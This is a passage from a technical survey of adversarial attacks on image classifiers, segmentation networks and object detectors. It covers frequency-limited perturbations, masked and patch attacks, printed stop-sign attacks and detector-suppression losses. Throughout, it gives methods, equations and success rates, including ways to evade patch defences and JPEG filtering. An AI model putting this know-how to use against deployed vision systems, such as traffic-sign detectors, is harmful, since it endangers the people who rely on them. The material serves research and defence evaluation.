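In *AdvDrop*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed detail from the image instead of adding a disturbance. They describe the lost detail as imperceptible and the resulting images as harder for existing defences to handle. The difference between the original and the altered image is still a perturbation δ, but where it falls depends partly on the picture, because a perfectly flat surface has no detail to remove.

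*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SSAH, which limits an attack to fine patterns more directly. SSAH combines a loss that needs no class labels with a wavelet penalty on coarse changes to the image.

The loss compares features, the list of numbers f(x) that a network computes just before its final classification layer. The attack works on a batch of images. For each attacked image x′, let s₁ be the cosine similarity between its features and those of its own clean version, and let s₂ be its similarity to whichever other image in the batch it resembles least. The loss is

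$$L_{\text{features}}=\big[\alpha s_1-\beta s_2\big]_+,\qquad \alpha=[s_1-m]_+,\qquad \beta=[1+m-s_2]_+$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and m is 0.2. Lowering this loss makes the attacked image less similar to its original and more similar to the unrelated image. The weights α and β shrink as each similarity nears its goal, which avoids unnecessary changes. At the start s₁ is 1, and if s₂ is 0.1, the loss is 0.8 × 1 − 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.69. By the time the similarities have reached 0.5 and 0.3, the expression in brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and the attack stops pushing.

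The penalty uses a function φ that applies the wavelet transform, discards the three fine coefficients of each block and reverses the transform:

$$D=\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_1,\qquad \text{total}=0.1\,D+L_{\text{features}}$$

With the Haar wavelet, φ replaces every pixel with the average of its 2 × 2 block. Adding 2 to every pixel in a block therefore adds 8 to the penalty, while changing the four pixels by +4, −4, −4 and +4 adds nothing. An optimiser minimises the total loss over 150 steps for CIFAR images and 200 for ImageNet.

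The table shows untargeted white-box results on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The last column measures the part of the perturbation that remains after φ.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change | ℓ2, as reported | FID | Coarse change, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 0.03 | 54.97 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 0.06 | 14.95 | 11.28 | 5.67 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 0.12 | 4.35 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
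| Carlini and Wagner | 99.27% | 0.04 | 1.51 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| Feature loss without the penalty | 98.56% | 0.01 | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 0.01 | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The ℓ2 figures cannot be ordinary lengths. PGD ran with ε = 8/255, which allows a length of at most 12.2 on a 224 × 224 image, but the table gives 54.97. Some figures in the last column are impossible for the same reason. Squared lengths would fit both columns without changing the ranking of the attacks.

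SSAH has the best FID and by far the least coarse change. Coarse change is a weak test because SSAH minimises nearly the same quantity, but FID is not part of its loss. Most of the FID advantage comes from the feature loss, which scores 4.63 without the frequency penalty and 3.90 with it. Carlini and Wagner's attack was also run with a setting that tries to make a wrong class beat the true one by a wide margin, which usually takes a larger perturbation than just causing an error. On the colour-distance measure that PerC-AL optimises, where lower is better, PerC-AL scored 91, SSAH 124 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 153. Luo, Lin and colleagues judged visibility from these measures and from example images, and did not test it with viewers.

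SSAH transferred fairly well for an attack with such small changes. On 200 photographs with a cap of 8/255, perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled Tencent's online classifier 38.0% of the time, Baidu's 36.6% and Microsoft's 18.7%. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled them 21.7%, 27.7% and 13.8% of the time.

### Are fine changes easier to filter out?

These experiments suggest that coarse changes survive defences but people see them more easily than fine changes, which a filter can remove. JPEG compression gives a reason to believe that fine changes are removable, because it usually rounds fine detail in larger steps. With a step of 40, a change of 8 to a coefficient usually disappears when JPEG rounds to the nearest multiple, but with a step of 10 it usually leaves a trace.

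*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured how much of each coefficient's magnitude survives compression. At quality 50, the block average kept more than 95% of its magnitude, the coarsest waves roughly 80–90%, and the finest only 15–20%. The ordinary boundary attack's failure against JPEG in Guo and colleagues' test is consistent with these measurements.

*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) finds that standard JPEG does not protect against newer attacks, and notes that its early successes came against weak methods such as FGSM. One reason may be that ordinary perturbations are not especially fine, though researchers disagree about this. Prakash and colleagues deny that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency, and found that wavelet denoising removed them better than block-based cosine filtering did. *Trans-defense* (2025) reports that most of the change falls in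 the fine wavelet coefficients.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that four attacks on CIFAR-10 made the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. However, they divided each change by the clean image's coefficient at that frequency. Photographs contain much less fine detail than coarse structure, so the same absolute change looks far larger at high frequencies. To support the finding, they proved that the ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency Fourier coefficient, and concluded that a small perturbation has to avoid low frequencies. But with their definition of the transform, the same bound holds for every frequency, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

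A rough calculation from the SSAH results, assuming both columns are squared lengths, puts 32% of PGD's total in coarse coefficients, 44% of Carlini and Wagner's and 3% of SSAH's. Noise spread evenly over all patterns would have 25% there, because one Haar coefficient in four is coarse. On ImageNet, at this scale, the two standard attacks are slightly more concentrated in coarse patterns than even noise. This could differ at other scales, because "coarse" here covers anything that survives averaging over 2 × 2 pixels.

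Filtering can also reduce accuracy on clean images. *Trans-defense* warns that deleting the fine coefficients would do this, because classifiers use them too, so it trains a denoising network on wavelet and pixel features together instead. Prakash and colleagues cite an earlier finding that JPEG compression reduced clean accuracy by 8%. A defender can therefore remove only some of the fine detail, and an attacker can still use the rest.

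An attacker who expects a filter can also include it in the optimisation. Several recent methods do this to protect photographs from misuse by image generators. *MetaCloak-JPEG* computes gradients through an approximation of JPEG, which moves the perturbation into low and middle frequencies. *DCT-Shield* (2025) optimises changes to the cosine coefficients inside the JPEG procedure, so that the changes withstand later compression. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) trains a generator to alter only the coarse wavelet component of a face. All three rely at least partly on coarse patterns, which suggests their designers also expect fine changes to be lost.

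There is less direct evidence on fine-band attacks. Luo, Lin and colleagues report that SSAH remained effective on CIFAR-10 after bit depth was reduced, but they did not test JPEG, which acts much more selectively on fine patterns. Deng and Karam tested only their full-frequency version against defended models. It lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 51.1%, compared with 62.5% under UAP, but this does not show whether fine patterns alone would succeed.

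Results against adversarial training are mixed. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, SSAH reduced accuracy only from 84.9% to about 79%, with a cap of 8/255. Twenty steps of PGD under the same cap had nearly halved the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so SSAH was probably a weak test of this defence. AdvDrop reduced accuracy even less, to 84.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is difficult to defend against. SSAH was much stronger against another defence, feature scattering, reducing accuracy from 90.0% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 4.9% on CIFAR-100. Wang, Feng and colleagues' cosine thresholds raised attack success on adversarially trained models, but the researchers do not report which frequencies their perturbations used.

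*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that ordinary networks depend heavily on high frequencies, which carry fine detail, so earlier transfer attacks concentrated too much on low ones. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that limiting perturbations to low frequencies did not help attacks transfer between ordinary models. The best frequency band depends on which frequencies the target model uses and how the image is processed before reaching it.

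### Does training against one type protect against another?

If ordinary adversarial training leaves models open to coarse perturbations, a defender needs to know how far any such training extends. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack. Three had ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. A fourth capped the largest change to any coefficient after JPEG's cosine transform:

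$$\lVert \mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The fifth, an elastic deformation, moved pixels smoothly over short distances, so the picture looked stretched. Each type had six or seven budgets, which made 32 attacks, and the researchers ran every attack against every trained model.

Training against one type of attack only partly protected models against others. Models trained on ℓ2 attacks did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks than models trained on ℓ∞, but better against all the other types, including the cosine-based attack. This is possibly because a cosine transform preserves ℓ2 length, so an ℓ2 limit applies equally to coarse and fine patterns. JPEG's colour conversion and rounding table make this only approximately true, and Kang and colleagues did not test the explanation.

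Training could also do harm. Models trained on large elastic deformations became more accurate against large deformations and less accurate against every other type.

Kang and colleagues stress that such comparisons need a range of budgets for each type of attack, since a small ε alone can make an attack look weak. They demonstrate this with a deliberately biased selection that makes the ℓ1 and elastic attacks appear stronger than they do in the full results. Several comparisons between pixel and frequency limits have the same problem, because nobody has shown that the two budgets are equivalent.

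*Frame the adversary* (2026) raises the related objection that most frequency-space attacks pick high or low frequencies by hand and then take PGD-style steps, so they may not find the most damaging perturbation that a limit on the coefficients allows. The paper instead derives its attack from the limit, and it also proposes using such limits to benchmark defences.

### What a frequency limit leaves open

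Limiting a perturbation to a frequency band, even a well-chosen one, does not control where in the image it falls. Changing one coefficient in a cosine or Fourier transform of a whole 224 × 224 image changes practically every pixel. In JPEG, which transforms the image in blocks, it changes up to 64 pixels. The perturbations in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, for example, avoid the finest patterns but still alter 96.9% of the pixels. For this reason, Li, Xu and colleagues, who work on attacks against object detectors, criticize frequency limits for treating the whole image alike.

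Wavelets are more local. One fine Haar coefficient affects four pixels, so an attacker could allow changes in some blocks and forbid them in others. SSAH instead penalizes coarse change equally in all blocks, and it does not penalize an alternating pattern, whether in a clear sky or in gravel. Luo, Lin and colleagues show examples in which the changes gather around edges and textures. The penalty does not require this, so the tendency must come from the network's gradients, and the changes might fall elsewhere with another network.

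An attack can also use a mask to limit position, but the two limits interfere with each other. Suppose an attack adds +2 to all four pixels of a block, a purely coarse change, and a mask then removes the change from the right-hand column because the object ends there. The remaining change, +2 on the left and 0 on the right, has a coarse coefficient of 2 and a left–right coefficient of 2. Cutting a coarse perturbation to an object's shape therefore creates fine detail along its outline.

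## Masks and patches confined to image regions, from 2018

A more direct way to control where changes fall is to change only a chosen region of the image. Some attacks add a perturbation to the pixels in that region, while others paste a patch over them. Several of these attacks succeed without changing the object itself, although many researchers assume that changes work best there.

### Adding to a region or replacing it

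Let M be a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) gives the usual form of a masked perturbation:

$$x' = x + M \odot \delta$$

The attacker runs FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack as usual, but only the values inside the region change. A patch instead replaces the pixels under it with its own values P:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P$$

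Suppose two pixels in the region have brightness 0.2 and 0.6. Adding 0.03 makes them 0.23 and 0.63, so the picture still shows through. A patch with the value 0.9 makes both 0.9. If the mask's entries are ½, the patch becomes translucent and the pixels become 0.55 and 0.75.

For a single known image x, adding a perturbation δ within a mask can produce the same result as replacing that region with a patch P, because the attacker can set P to x + δ. But a patch can have the same content whatever lies beneath it, so an attacker can reuse it on other images or print it. Patches usually have no limit on magnitude beyond the valid range of pixel values, so they fix the position of the change, while the optimiser determines its magnitude and distribution.

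Masked attacks often still cap the change to each pixel value, so they cannot make larger changes inside the region to compensate for leaving the other pixels unchanged.

### A patch in the corner

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) chose the region by hand. They placed a 42 × 42 pixel square, about 2% of the image, near a corner of a 299 × 299 photograph, where it was least likely to cover the main object. They optimised the square's content against Inception-v3 by raising the target class's score and lowering the score of whichever class currently scored highest.

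In one version, the patch's pixels could take any value, including values that no image file can hold. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. In the other, they clipped the patch to valid pixel values after every step.

A patch made for one image worked only on that image and in its original position. Moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. To make reusable patches, the researchers drew a random training image and a random location at each step. They made patches for 14 target classes and tested each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

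| Patch | Pixel values | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class ranked first | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image and place | Unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Reusable | Unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Reusable | Valid | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to real images. Success rates varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With valid pixel values, the baseball patch worked on more than 90% of images from most of the original classes, while the volcano patch usually worked on fewer than a quarter. Hardly any patch worked on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that targets with a distinctive global shape, such as a volcano, are harder to fit into a small patch than targets with a distinctive local texture.

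Luo, Boix and colleagues had left open whether an attack could succeed by changing only the background. LaVAN shows that it can if the perturbation's magnitude is unlimited. But the patch is not a small perturbation. If each of its 5,292 values changed by half the brightness range, its ℓ2 length would be 36, more than twice the length produced by changing every value in the image by 8/255.

### Changing the output somewhere else

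Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, kept the attack and its target apart by design. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attacker can change pixels in one place and look for errors in another. They used one mask, M, for the pixels that the attack may change and another, F, for the pixels whose labels it should change. The two do not overlap:

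$$\min_\delta \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(t_j,\, f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(\hat y_j,\, f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big), \qquad M\odot F=0$$

J is the classification loss at pixel j, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and ŷ is the network's label for the clean image. The first sum pushes the chosen pixels towards t, and the second keeps the other pixels' labels unchanged.

The main tests used 150 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The attack changed only static areas, such as roads and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles as the nearest background class. Nakka and Salzmann then required a gap between the changed pixels and the nearest moving object. The table shows the share of attacked pixels that took the intended label under an ℓ∞ attack. The attack stopped at 90% success, so 90% is effectively the maximum.

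| Network | Accuracy on clean images (mean overlap) | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |

FCN labels each pixel mainly from its immediate surroundings. The other networks use more of the image, so distant changes can affect how they label the vehicles. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. The use of context explains the results better than accuracy does, because DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN but more vulnerable. A wider gap also leaves fewer pixels to change, so distance may not explain the whole decline.

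Another test divided the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and used a group penalty, like the one in SAPF, to select the most useful blocks to perturb. The attack then discarded the other blocks and optimised the perturbation again. With 95% of the static area left unchanged, it succeeded on 44% of the attacked pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and 1% for FCN.

Confining the attack to a smaller area required larger changes. In the examples that Nakka and Salzmann used to test a detection method, the largest change for PSANet was 0.02 when the attack could use the whole static area and 0.10 when it could use only selected blocks. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose from 1.14 to 5.10.

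They also trained one reusable patch per network for the centre of the image. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 11% of PSPNet's. They describe both networks as vulnerable at this size, which fits PSANet much better than PSPNet. A patch covering 9% of the image changed 90% of PSANet's labels and 83% of PSPNet's.

A mask that excludes the background therefore rules out attacks that can work, especially on networks that use context. A model tested only with such a mask may resist every change on the object but still fail when something beside it changes. However, neither study compared the same attack on the object and on the background with equal area and budget, so they do not show that the background is the better place to attack. FCN's results also suggest that nearby pixels matter most for a network with a small receptive field.

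Another reason to perturb the background is that changes there are less noticeable than changes to the object. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows only small changes on the object and larger ones behind it. At each step, the attack limits the changes to each part separately, then combines the two parts to compute the next gradient. It also has to keep the background noise from attracting attention.

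### Using the difference between two images

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used the images to determine the region. They worked with the targeted boundary attack, which starts from a photograph of the target class instead of noise and moves towards the photograph under attack while keeping the target label. The attack takes random sideways steps to help it find a route.

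Wherever the two photographs already match, a random change only creates a difference that the attack must later remove. Brunner and colleagues therefore multiply each random step η by the current difference between the images and restore its original length:

$$M=\lvert x_{\text{adv}}-x\rvert, \qquad \eta'=\frac{M\odot\eta}{\lVert M\odot\eta\rVert_2}$$

If two images differ by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 at three pixels, the mask changes an equal step of (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) to (0.97, 0.24, 0). The attack recomputes the mask at every step. The mask blocks a pixel only where the two images match exactly. It contains no information about where the object is, so if the backgrounds differ more than the objects do, most of the change goes to the background.

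The researchers attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a random target class for each. They counted an attack as successful if, within 15,000 queries, the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89, which corresponds to an average change of about 13 brightness steps. They also tried Perlin noise, a smooth, coarse pattern from computer graphics, in place of independent random values.

| Random steps | Success without the mask | Success with the mask |
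|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 33% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 57% | 80% |

With Perlin noise, the mask also reduced the median number of queries from 10,826 to 5,485. Adding gradients from a substitute model raised success from 80% to 85%. Brunner and colleagues tested the mask separately and in combination, so their results are fairly clear evidence that controlling position can make an attack more efficient. The results also show that the mask works well with coarse patterns, even though masking adds fine detail.

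### Following the model's saliency map

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel affects a model's output. Zhang, Wang and Ruan (2020), in *Fooling Object Detectors*, used one to choose where to change images for a competition. Contestants could change at most 2% of an image's pixels (5,000 in a 500 × 500 image), in no more than ten connected regions. The rules did not limit how much each pixel could change.

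Their method finds the region first and computes the perturbation afterwards:

1. Average the loss gradient over several noisy copies of the image to get a stable saliency map.
2. Keep the pixels whose saliency exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. Smooth the mask with a "half-neighbour" rule: include a pixel if at least half of its neighbours are in the mask, and otherwise leave it out. Alternate between a large neighbourhood that shrinks over time and one of 3 × 3 pixels.
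4. If the mask still breaks the rules, raise the threshold and start again from step 2.
5. Run PGD inside the finished mask.

The half-neighbour rule removes isolated pixels and fills small holes, so scattered points turn into a few solid areas. The attack targeted the detectors YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN by lowering their confidence that any object was present. In the examples, the changes fell on parts such as a horse's eye or a person's body.

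The method came 17th in the competition with a score of 2,414.87 over 1,000 images. It is unclear how much the saliency map helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the same number of pixels in other positions. After looking at other leading entries, they concluded that thin lines disrupted the detectors more than solid blocks did and used fewer pixels, while location mattered less. Lines may work better because they cross the areas covered by more of the network's filters. If so, the half-neighbour rule may have been a disadvantage, since it favours blocks.

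*CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a method for computing saliency maps, reports that PGD with changes capped at 12/255 still fooled the model when confined to the most important regions, and that the changes were much less visible. Some reduction in visibility is unsurprising, because the same cap over a smaller area gives a smaller total change.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues for changing the object, but warns that the sharp border of a segmentation model's mask may leave a visible outline. Such a mask also treats every part of the object as equally important. The paper's method instead trains a network to produce a graded map along with the perturbation. Li, Xu and colleagues later examined the drawbacks of a hard foreground mask in attacks on detectors.

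### Learning the mask with the perturbation

The sparse attacks described earlier learn masks pixel by pixel, mostly to reduce the number of changes. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, learned a mask for a printed stop sign that should fool a detector but still look like an ordinary, weathered sign. They confined the mask to the sign's octagonal shape. At the start, its entries were 1 on the red background and 0 on the white letters and border, where changes would be easiest to see. The attack then adjusted the mask M and the perturbation δ together:

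$$\min_{\delta,\,M}\; \alpha\lVert M\odot\delta\rVert_p+\beta\lVert M\rVert_p+\gamma\,\mathrm{RPS}(M\odot\delta)-L(x+M\odot\delta,\,y)$$

The first term limits the size of the perturbation, and the second is meant to limit its area. RPS, the "real-world perturbation score", measures how much the changes differ from marks such as graffiti and stickers in real photographs. The last term raises the detector's loss. During the optimisation, the researchers varied the sign's size, angle, lighting and background so that the attack would still work after being printed and photographed.

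The second term does not measure area reliably. Halving every mask entry and doubling every value of δ halves the penalty without changing the perturbed sign, unless a separate limit on δ prevents the doubling. As in SAIF, a mask with values between 0 and 1 affects both where the perturbation falls and how large it is.

Xue and colleagues photographed each printed sign from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors. They compared their signs with those from two earlier methods, Lu, Sibai and Fabry's (2017) and Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter (2018). Each earlier method had a version with smaller changes and one with larger changes.

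| Sign | ℓ2 size | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural AE, first sign | 35,266 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Natural AE, second sign | 29,362 | 57.8% | 80.0% |
| Natural AE, for YOLO v2 | 39,866 | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| Lu and colleagues, smaller | 65,801 | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, larger | 95,381 | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| ShapeShifter, smaller | 53,989 | 42.2% | 55.6% |
| ShapeShifter, larger | 65,736 | 80.0% | 93.3% |

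The Natural AE signs had much smaller changes than the others and usually succeeded more often than the weaker versions of the earlier attacks, but the larger ShapeShifter sign succeeded most often. Each setting had only 45 photographs, so one photograph shifts the success rate by 2.2 percentage points, and small differences are weak evidence.

The mask's effect on its own is unclear because Xue and colleagues never removed only the mask. They removed all three penalties at once, which produced a heavily altered sign. They used the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and the images themselves to judge how natural the signs looked, and did not ask observers.

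Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, learned both the shape and the content of a patch. Their targets were CLIP models, which represent images and text in a common form so that software can match a picture with a description. They wanted one patch that would work on any image and on models they had not used to make it. The mask has one entry between 0 and 1 per pixel, and the attack minimises

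$$L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\lVert M\rVert_1+\beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(M)+\mathrm{TV}(P)\big)$$

L_adv is the similarity between the model's representations of the attacked and the clean image. The second term penalises large patches. TV (total variation) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth patches with smooth edges.

Huang and colleagues made patches using 16, 32 or 64 substitute models and tested them on nine others. The average attack success rate in classification across eight datasets was 49.9% with 16 models, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. They attribute the improvement to the additional models, but they also reduced the size penalty α each time, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then 1 × 10⁻⁵.

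That change could lead to much larger masks. A mask covering all 50,176 pixels would add a penalty of 1.5 at the first setting but only 0.5 at the last. If the similarity is the usual cosine measure, the attack can lower it by at most 2, so covering much of the image is far more worthwhile at the last setting. Without the sizes of the finished patches, the jump to 96.0% is weak evidence that using more substitute models makes a better small patch.

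### A patch that people rarely notice

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, chose both the place and the content of a patch with visibility in mind. To find the place, they score every possible position by adding up the following quantity over the pixels that the patch would cover:

$$\frac{J_y}{\mathrm{Sens}}=J_y\,(\sigma+\lambda)$$

J_y is a pixel's importance for the correct class, computed with the saliency method Grad-CAM. σ measures how much the image varies around the pixel, using the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, and λ is a small constant. Ignoring λ, a smooth pixel with importance 0.9 and variation 0.1 scores 0.09, while a textured one with importance 0.5 and variation 0.4 scores 0.20. The rule can therefore select a less important place if the texture there can hide more.

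IAP starts with the original pixels, so its patch is in effect a masked perturbation with no cap on the size of the changes. The loss pushes the model's prediction towards the target class and penalises changes in smooth areas. Each step averages the gradient over the three colour channels and changes all three values of a pixel by the same proportion. A pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) might become (0.88, 0.44, 0.22), which is brighter but keeps the same base colour.

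The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target class. The patches were 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. Google Patch is the original reusable patch by Brown and colleagues (2017). GDPA blends a generated patch into the picture, and masked PGD limits the change to each pixel value to 16/255. LPIPS and SSIM compare only the area under the patch.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | LPIPS | SSIM | Swin Base: success | LPIPS | SSIM |
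|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1% | 0.74 | 0.010 | 97.9% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| LaVAN | 100% | 0.78 | 0.010 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.004 |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 0.57 | 0.350 | 85.1% | 0.54 | 0.360 |
| Masked PGD | 97.8% | 0.24 | 0.790 | 70.5% | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 0.12 | 0.940 | 99.4% | 0.07 | 0.970 |

Google Patch and LaVAN were not meant to be invisible, so masked PGD is the most useful comparison. IAP was more successful and less visible than masked PGD by these measures, although it had no cap on magnitude.

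Dutta and Zhang also tested visibility with 28 people, all with a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of clean and attacked images and could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither had been attacked. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for masked PGD and 4.2% for IAP. This is much better evidence than a quality score, but the option to answer "neither" made it easy for people to disregard a faint suspicion. An ABX test would be stricter. The obvious noise in the masked PGD images may also have led people to look for the wrong kind of change.

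Most of the reduction in visibility seems to come from the patch's content rather than its location. Dutta and Zhang credit their update rule with most of IAP's invisibility. When they replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser that can change each colour channel separately, success rose slightly but the patches became much easier to see. Larger patches succeeded more often, with a success rate of 99.4% when they covered 14% of the image and 72.2% when they covered 2%. They were also less visible, because the attack could spread its changes over more pixels.

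IAP's low visibility also helps it get past defences that look for a conspicuous patch. Against SAC, which is designed to find and remove patches, IAP succeeded on every image, while masked PGD succeeded on 11.6% and LaVAN on 3.8%. Its success against five other defences ranged from 78.6% to 99.8%. With IAP, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch in 54% to 81% of attacked images, depending on the model, whereas some defences rely on the patch drawing the model's attention. Karmon and colleagues had similarly found that the network's gradients often did not single out LaVAN's visible patches.

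## An object-by-object limit for attacks on detectors, 2023

A mask or patch usually covers one region, but an attack that aims to blind an object detector has to hide every object, and a street photograph may contain thirty cars and pedestrians. In 2023, Li, Xu and colleagues criticised image-level clipping for leaving the position and distribution of changes uncontrolled, and in the same paper they proposed an attack called LGP (local perturbations with adaptively global attacks). LGP penalises changes less near each object and updates these penalties as objects disappear from the detector's output.

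### From candidate boxes to detections

A detector first produces far more boxes than there are objects. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *TOG* how YOLOv3 does this. The network divides the image into grids of several sizes, and each grid cell predicts several candidate boxes. Each candidate has a centre, a width, a height, a probability that it contains any object (its objectness) and a probability for each class.

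The detector then discards every candidate whose score (objectness times the highest class probability) is below a threshold. Next, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. If two candidates overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the higher score. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which mAP50 also uses.

Suppose three candidates around a dog score 0.72, 0.60 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.25. The detector drops the weakest, and NMS then keeps only the one that scored 0.72. If an attack suppresses only that candidate, the 0.60 candidate takes its place and the detector still finds the dog. An attack therefore has to deal with many candidates per object, including some that do not appear in the normal output.

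YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes together. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN begin with a region proposal network (RPN), which picks out boxes likely to contain an object. A later stage classifies these proposals and adjusts their edges. Some newer detectors learn a small set of proposals and need neither an RPN nor NMS.

### Earlier attacks and their limits

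Dense adversary generation (DAG) treats detection as classifying many proposals at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, gave each proposal a wrong label and used gradients to raise that label's score above the correct label's. To stop neighbouring boxes from replacing the attacked ones, they loosened the region proposal network's duplicate filter, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. DAG reduced one Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 69.1% to 5.9% on the PASCAL VOC photographs. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the finished perturbations, which left the magnitudes unchanged, the detector scored 68.7%, so the arrangement of the perturbations caused nearly all the damage.

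*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (RAP; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the region proposal network (RPN). It lowers the proposals' confidence and pushes the predicted corrections to each box's position and size towards huge values. Against a Faster R-CNN on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it reduced mAP50 from 59.2% to 5.1%.

Chow and colleagues' TOG attacks can make objects vanish, invent objects or change their labels. To make objects vanish, the attack keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the image as if the correct answer were "no objects". This reduced a YOLOv3 detector's score on PASCAL VOC from 83.4% to 0.3%.

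CWA comes from research on adversarial training. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) found that one object or class could dominate the loss and leave others unaffected. If nine candidate boxes match people and one matches a dog, an ordinary average gives the people 90% of the weight. CWA averages within each class first, so people and dogs get half each. It also caps each object's loss. These steps balance the goal of the attack across objects, but not the size of the perturbation.

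According to Li, Xu and colleagues, all of these attacks clip the perturbation over the whole image. TOG does this, with a cap of about 8/255, and so does CWA. DAG originally had no cap beyond the valid pixel range. It scaled each iteration's update so that no pixel value changed by more than half a brightness level, and it stopped once every targeted proposal was misclassified or after 150 iterations. RAP stops if the PSNR drops below 30 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about eight brightness levels. The criticism still applies, because none of these rules sets different limits for an object and its background.

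The whole-image limits came from work on classifiers, where the image is the only target. They also suit attacks in which one perturbation must fool hundreds of overlapping proposals. Chen, Kung and Chen compare the objects in a picture to the images that a universal perturbation must fool.

### Choosing and tracking proposals

Li, Xu and colleagues designed LGP to work on the detector's raw boxes, before NMS, so that it would not depend on an RPN or any other particular component. A one-stage detector can produce thousands of boxes per image, so for each object in the clean image they select the five with the highest IoU and the five with the highest classification scores. The scores matter when another object hides part of the target, because a confident box may then overlap poorly with the true one.

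The detector's boxes move as the image changes, so at each iteration LGP matches every originally selected box to the most similar box in the new output, judged by overlap and score, and attacks that one. Each object thus keeps its own group of targets throughout the attack. On Faster R-CNN, LGP started with 34 targets per image on average, compared with 2,000 for PGD.

The main tests used the true object boxes from the dataset to choose targets, which a real attacker may not have. Using the detector's own predictions on the clean image instead worked even better, lowering the final mAP50 from 5.9% to 2.1% on TOOD, a one-stage detector, and from 5.2% to 4.3% on S²A-Net, a detector for aerial images.

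### Three losses with one aim

For each target, LGP tries to make the prediction resemble background. A shape loss pulls the box's width w and height h towards ζw and ζh. On COCO, ζ is 0.1, so a box of 40 × 30 pixels gets a target size of 4 × 3. On DOTA, a set of aerial photographs with many small objects, ζ is 3 and the target is 120 × 90. The loss measures the difference with the smooth ℓ1 function:

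$$d(m,n)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 (m-n)^2 & \text{if } |m-n|<1\\ |m-n|-\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The location loss is the IoU between the predicted and the true box, minus the distance d between their centres. Lowering it moves the prediction away from the object. The class loss raises the score for "background", or uses ordinary cross-entropy where a detector has no such score. With N targets, the combined attack loss is

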